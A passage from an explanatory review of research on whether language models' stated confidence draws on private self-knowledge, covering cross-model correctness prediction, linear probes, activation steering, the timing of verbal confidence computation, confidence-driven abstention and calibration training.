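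The tests used older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, agreement between five samples was well calibrated on GSM8K, with an ECE of 0.017, but the same method had an ECE of 0.213 on the harder GSM-Hard. The new method reduced this to 0.056 and raised AUROC from 0.811 to 0.844. However, its prompts led to fewer right answers (45% against 56%), and the agreement scores were not tuned on known answers, so the comparison overstates how much the extra option contributes.

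None of these calculations can catch a mistake that the model repeats with high confidence every time, because that requires evidence from outside the model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* describes work in which comparing a model's answer with a second model's provided useful information, even when the second model was weaker. The second model helps only where its mistakes differ from the first model's, so the comparison would still miss a misconception common in the training data of both.

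## Whether the label draws on knowledge only the model has

Lin, Hilton and Evans proposed that GPT-3 contains a signal about its own answers. A model's uncertainty label may be a poor report of such a signal, or it may be a general judgement of how hard a question is or how plausible an answer looks, which any model of similar ability could make. A second model can help test this by predicting whether the first will answer correctly. If the first model has private knowledge of its own correctness, it should predict its own successes better than the second model can.

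### Two models predict themselves and each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026; first posted September 2025) made this comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B answered MMLU questions in free text, and a judge model with access to the right answers marked their responses. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to predict "yes" or "no" for whether a response was right, once on about 10,000 of its own marked responses and, separately, once on about 10,000 of the other model's. They used the probability of "yes" as the confidence and tested it on about 3,500 further questions.

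In one version the predictor saw the question and the response, and in the other it saw only the question. A predictor that sees the response can check it against its own knowledge. If Llama answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, Qwen can mark this wrong just by knowing that the capital is Canberra. The score then measures Qwen's knowledge of geography. Without the response, Qwen has to estimate whether Llama will get the question right.

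| Whose answers | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |

The question-only accuracies are almost the same for both predictors, but they are not very informative. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so always predicting "yes" would do about as well as any of the four.

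AUROC is more informative. Given only the question, Qwen predicted both models better than Llama did, by 0.031 for its own answers and 0.006 for Llama's. Subtracting the other model's AUROC from the self-prediction AUROC for each set of answers, then averaging the two differences, cancels out Qwen's general superiority and leaves self-prediction ahead by 0.013. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so none of these results is convincing alone, and the advantage is tiny even if it is real.

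When the predictors saw the response, self-prediction did worse than prediction by the other model, by an average of 0.017 for the large pair and 0.014 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. This is probably because a model that lacks a fact when it answers still lacks it when it checks the answer, while another model may have it.

Fine-tuning might have hidden some private knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also had five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters predict, without any training, whether each model's answers were correct. Qwen3-8B made the best predictions for all five models, with AUROCs from 0.794 to 0.844, and its lowest score was for its own answers. The other four models all predicted the correctness of Mistral-7B's answers better than Mistral-7B did.

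The researchers conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness, and that predicting correctness is a general skill learned from records of past answers. As further evidence, they report that Qwen3-8B predicted the correctness of its own answers better after training on the records of eight models (AUROC 0.867) than after training on its own record alone (0.835). After the eight-model training, it also did better on Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.876 against 0.853). In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the model being judged lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, so nearly all of the skill was independent of which model had answered.

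### Questions on which models disagree

Anthropic's 2022 paper found a small advantage for self-prediction, using two models of similar ability with different training data. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later result, because most test questions can't reveal such an advantage. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. A method that predicted the second model's success perfectly would also be right about the first model 80% of the time, without using any information about the first model.

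In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) measured agreement of about this size between Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained linear probes to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly, using the activations the question produced in either that model or another one. Across all test questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. They then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A question's general difficulty does little to predict correctness in these cases, since the question was easy for one model and hard for the other.

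On these questions, a model's own activations were the better guide for all three models on all three factual datasets, but had no advantage on two maths datasets. The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think this advantage reflects whether the model retrieves a particular fact. The difficulty of a maths problem may depend more on its structure, which any model can read from the question.

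The advantage is also small. In a version of the test that added Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's own probe beat the best other probe on TriviaQA by 0.034 AUROC, which closed 6.8% of the gap between the other probe and a perfect score. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the other probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. A model's activations therefore contain some private information about factual questions, but on the questions where that information matters, the probe was only slightly better than guessing. The maths result also weakens the case that GPT-3's labels, which were all for arithmetic, drew on a private signal.

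Models may have more private knowledge of their behaviour than of their correctness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with those of models from other families that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were better for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. But a model could explain a wrong answer accurately without detecting that the answer was wrong.

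### Past results in the prompt

If labels depend on general skill and a record of past answers, a few-shot prompt can supply the record. To test this, Xiao and colleagues searched a model's past answers for the five most similar to the one being judged. They put these in the prompt, each marked right or wrong, and asked the predictor for a percentage.

When Qwen3-32B judged Gemma3-27B's answers on MMLU, the five examples lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.119 and raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796. For Llama3.1-8B's answers, ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.103 and AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.862. The examples did not improve the smaller Qwen3-8B's predictions on MMLU, and the researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum level of ability to use them. But on TriviaQA, the examples raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC for Gemma's answers from 0.687 to 0.755.

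Examples taken from similar questions improved both the ranking of answers and the percentages, whereas Anthropic's 20 random examples mainly improved the percentages. Similar questions can show that a model does well on geography and badly on law, which random ones rarely do. The examples showed a different model's results, so the improvement can't have come from self-knowledge.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for a Python programming task. Success earned a dollar and failure cost a dollar. Before each contract, the model stated its probability of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. All of this stayed in the prompt, so by the ninth contract the model could draw on up to eight of its own attempts and their outcomes. The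 researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and ran 512 sequences.

A forecaster who ignored the tasks and only counted past results would soon predict about 50%. Every model's average prediction was still above that at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident and by the fifth contract accepted only about half of the offers, so its profit rose. GPT-4.5 and other Claude Sonnet models also earned much more with experience.

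AUROC improved only slightly in most models and fell in several small ones, so the higher profits came mainly from caution. For example, suppose a model gives 90% to every task it can do and 70% to every task it can't. It ranks the tasks perfectly, but it accepts them all and earns nothing on average. If it responds to its failures by lowering these figures to 60% and 40%, it accepts only the tasks it can do and earns an average of 50 cents per contract.

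Barkan and colleagues switched off written reasoning in this experiment because a reasoning model could have solved the task before stating its confidence. In a separate test on longer software tasks, they asked the models for a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The researchers also mention that Fang and colleagues put a summary of past successes and failures in the prompt, which would take less space than whole attempts.

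Newer models are still overconfident when they have no record to consult. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on computer terminal tasks before starting them. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, their success rates fell more than their predictions did, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

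### An accuracy signal that the stated number leaves out

The comparisons between models test whether a signal is private, which is separate from whether a model contains a better signal than its label shows. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a better signal in base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

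The researchers first had a model answer each question 50 times, with no mention of confidence, and recorded the share of right answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. Next, they asked the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem, and trained another probe to predict the number the model would state.

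Each probe is a list of weights, which defines a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for a good label but does not use it when it writes the number.

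Two probes can have directions at right angles and still give identical outputs, if they read different activations that always have the same value. Right angles are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a model's stated confidence doesn't draw on its internal information about accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that a single pair of directions can mislead. They also compared ten directions for each quantity and found the two sets about as far apart as random ones. The poor calibration of the stated numbers is more direct evidence, because a probe could predict accuracy well.

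The relationship changed when one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. In a related comparison of average activations, the two directions had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt. The researchers attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their combined prompt asks for the rating first, so the written solution can't have influenced the rating, though the instruction to solve the problem could have. Most few-shot prompts put the label after the answer, so this result may not apply to them.

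To bring the stated number into line with the accuracy signal, Miao and Ungar used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes:

1. They asked the same questions with 11 different notes about how confident to be. For each question, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25% from those for ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences over all questions. Because each subtraction used one question, the resulting vector reflects the stated confidence rather than the question's difficulty.
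2. They added different multiples of this vector and recorded the average rating each one produced. On maths problems, Llama's average rating was 18% with strong negative steering, 45% with none and 86% with strong positive steering.
3. For a new question, the accuracy probe estimated the chance of success, and the researchers corrected this estimate using questions with known results.
4. They applied the multiple that usually produced that rating, and averaged 50 ratings.

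On the maths problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The second step shows that the vector controls the stated number, but the gain in calibration comes from the probe, and a program could print the probe's estimate without steering the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains reasoning models to state a calibrated probe's score, so everyday use requires neither the probe nor steering.

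These results suggest that labels poorly reflect an internal signal, but they do not establish that the signal is available only to the model. The probe was given only the question, and its main results were not compared with those of a probe on another model's activations. The calibration test used the MATH dataset, where Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' activations predict correctness just as well as the model's own. The signal may therefore be an estimate of difficulty that the model does not express accurately in its labels.

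A simpler form of steering pushes every answer the same way. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) weakened a direction linked to inflated confidence and improved ECE and the Brier score in six combinations of model and dataset. In most of them, moderate suppression worked best, and stronger suppression stopped helping or made calibration worse.

### Tracing the number to the end of the answer

Miao and Ungar's models rated their confidence before answering. When the label comes after the answer, as in most few-shot prompts, the model could compute it when writing the label or earlier, while processing the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Their prompts contained the question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break and a request for a confidence rating.

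A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on a request that comes later. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model must have computed something relevant before the request. The researchers intervened on those activations in five ways.

| Intervention | What the researchers did | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added a vector for high or low confidence at the line break | It rose or fell accordingly |
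| Patching | Replaced the answer's activations with averages, then restored the original activations at the line break | It dropped to the lowest level, then partly recovered |
| Noising | Replaced the activations at the line break with averages | It became less reliable |
| Swapping | Copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one | It fell |
| Blocking | Stopped the position that produces the rating from reading the line break | It changed in about 21% of cases |

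The same steering, patching and noising had no effect at the next token. Copying activations between two high-confidence questions didn't lower the rating, so the line break carries information about confidence, not only about the answer's content.

Kumaran and colleagues also used blocking to trace where the information behind the rating comes from. When they stopped the rating position from reading the question and answer directly, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. When they stopped the line break after the answer from reading the answer, 21% changed. They conclude that the model evaluates the answer automatically, stores the result just after it, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. But blocking the line break left most ratings unchanged, and it had no effect with a longer prompt. The researchers think the information can also travel through other tokens, and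 they describe retrieval as the main route rather than the only one.

They also tested whether the stored information is just the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the stated ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. This agrees with Lin, Hilton and Evans's evidence that GPT-3 was not just copying its answer logit. However, the rating was less accurate than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

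A label that depends on the answer must reflect more than the question's difficulty. It could still reflect a general judgement of whether the answer fits the question, and another model that read the same text might store a similar evaluation.

### Does confidence drive the decision to abstain?

The confidence number a model states could also be unrelated to what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects whether it abstains. They gave each SimpleQA question four answer options and measured the model's confidence in the one it chose. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

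GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Confidence from the first round predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Its stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the option probabilities did. The same was true of the other three models.

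The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions it had answered correctly. On 25 of them, its best option was far more probable than abstaining, and on the other 25 the two probabilities were closer. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding it reduced abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute two thirds of this effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, and about a quarter to a change in how confidence affects the decision. The first part is close to true by definition, because the model outputs its most probable option and so abstains exactly when abstaining is more probable than every answer. A vector built from the gap between those probabilities might directly control the tendency to choose the abstain option, without changing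 any estimate of whether an answer is right.

In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold. Abstention rose with the threshold, and confidence from the first round still predicted which questions GPT-4o would answer. This result doesn't depend on a steering vector, but the researchers varied only the threshold, so the link between confidence and the decision is a correlation.

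The internal signal was also a poor guide to correctness. Just before Gemma answered, its activations predicted whether it would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59, and information about correctness beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. Miao and Ungar's probe did much better, perhaps because maths problems vary widely in difficulty, while SimpleQA questions are all hard. If so, much of what an accuracy probe detects is question difficulty.

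Later experiments give mixed evidence about how stated confidence relates to a model's readiness to commit to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on work with Gemma 4 31B. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered reasoning models along a direction for committing to a proposed answer instead of going back over it. This changed stated confidence by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 9, while steering down along a confidence direction changed it by more than two points at almost every starting level. The word "commitment" means different things in the two studies, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

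### What confidence training changes

If a model contains a signal that it reports badly, training should be able to improve the report without changing much else. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence after its answer, using a reward equivalent to RLCR's.

ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. A constant label equal to the final accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained labels also separated right answers from wrong ones.

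Guo and colleagues then compared the model before and after training. Its predictions changed mainly at the confidence digit and hardly at all in the reasoning. A measure of how similarly the two versions arrange their activations stayed close to its maximum in every layer. They conclude that training sharpened a signal that was already there. This is good evidence that labels reflect an existing signal poorly, though an overall measure of similarity could miss a change in a few directions that matter for confidence. They also replaced activations at single tokens, but they call the resulting evidence only suggestive.

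*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports an even larger improvement in the correlation between confidence and accuracy, from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after it. The first figure is for confidence stated in words and the second is for a linear probe, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training.

Training can also improve a label by teaching a model which tasks are hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested this in AI agents by comparing their confidence across tasks and across repeated attempts at the same task. The best version raised AUROC across tasks by 0.072, to 0.897, but no version became significantly better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one on the same task. Difficulty is the same for every attempt at a task, so this result favours the view that labels are judgements of difficulty.

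### A signal can be internal without being private

The two readings are largely compatible, because a model may hold an estimate of difficulty in its activations and report it badly. Steering and confidence training both improved the report, which supports the first reading whatever the signal consists of. Predictions by other models and the comparison of repeated attempts suggest that the signal is mostly a general judgement of difficulty. The clearest exception is factual recall, where a model's own activations have a small advantage that difficulty can't easily explain.

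Researchers could test how much the exception matters by repeating Miao and Ungar's steering, but setting the target confidence with a probe on a different model's activations. If calibration improved just as much, the better label would not depend on knowledge only the model has. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that it would improve as much on maths problems, but that on factual questions the model's own probe would do slightly better where the two models disagree.
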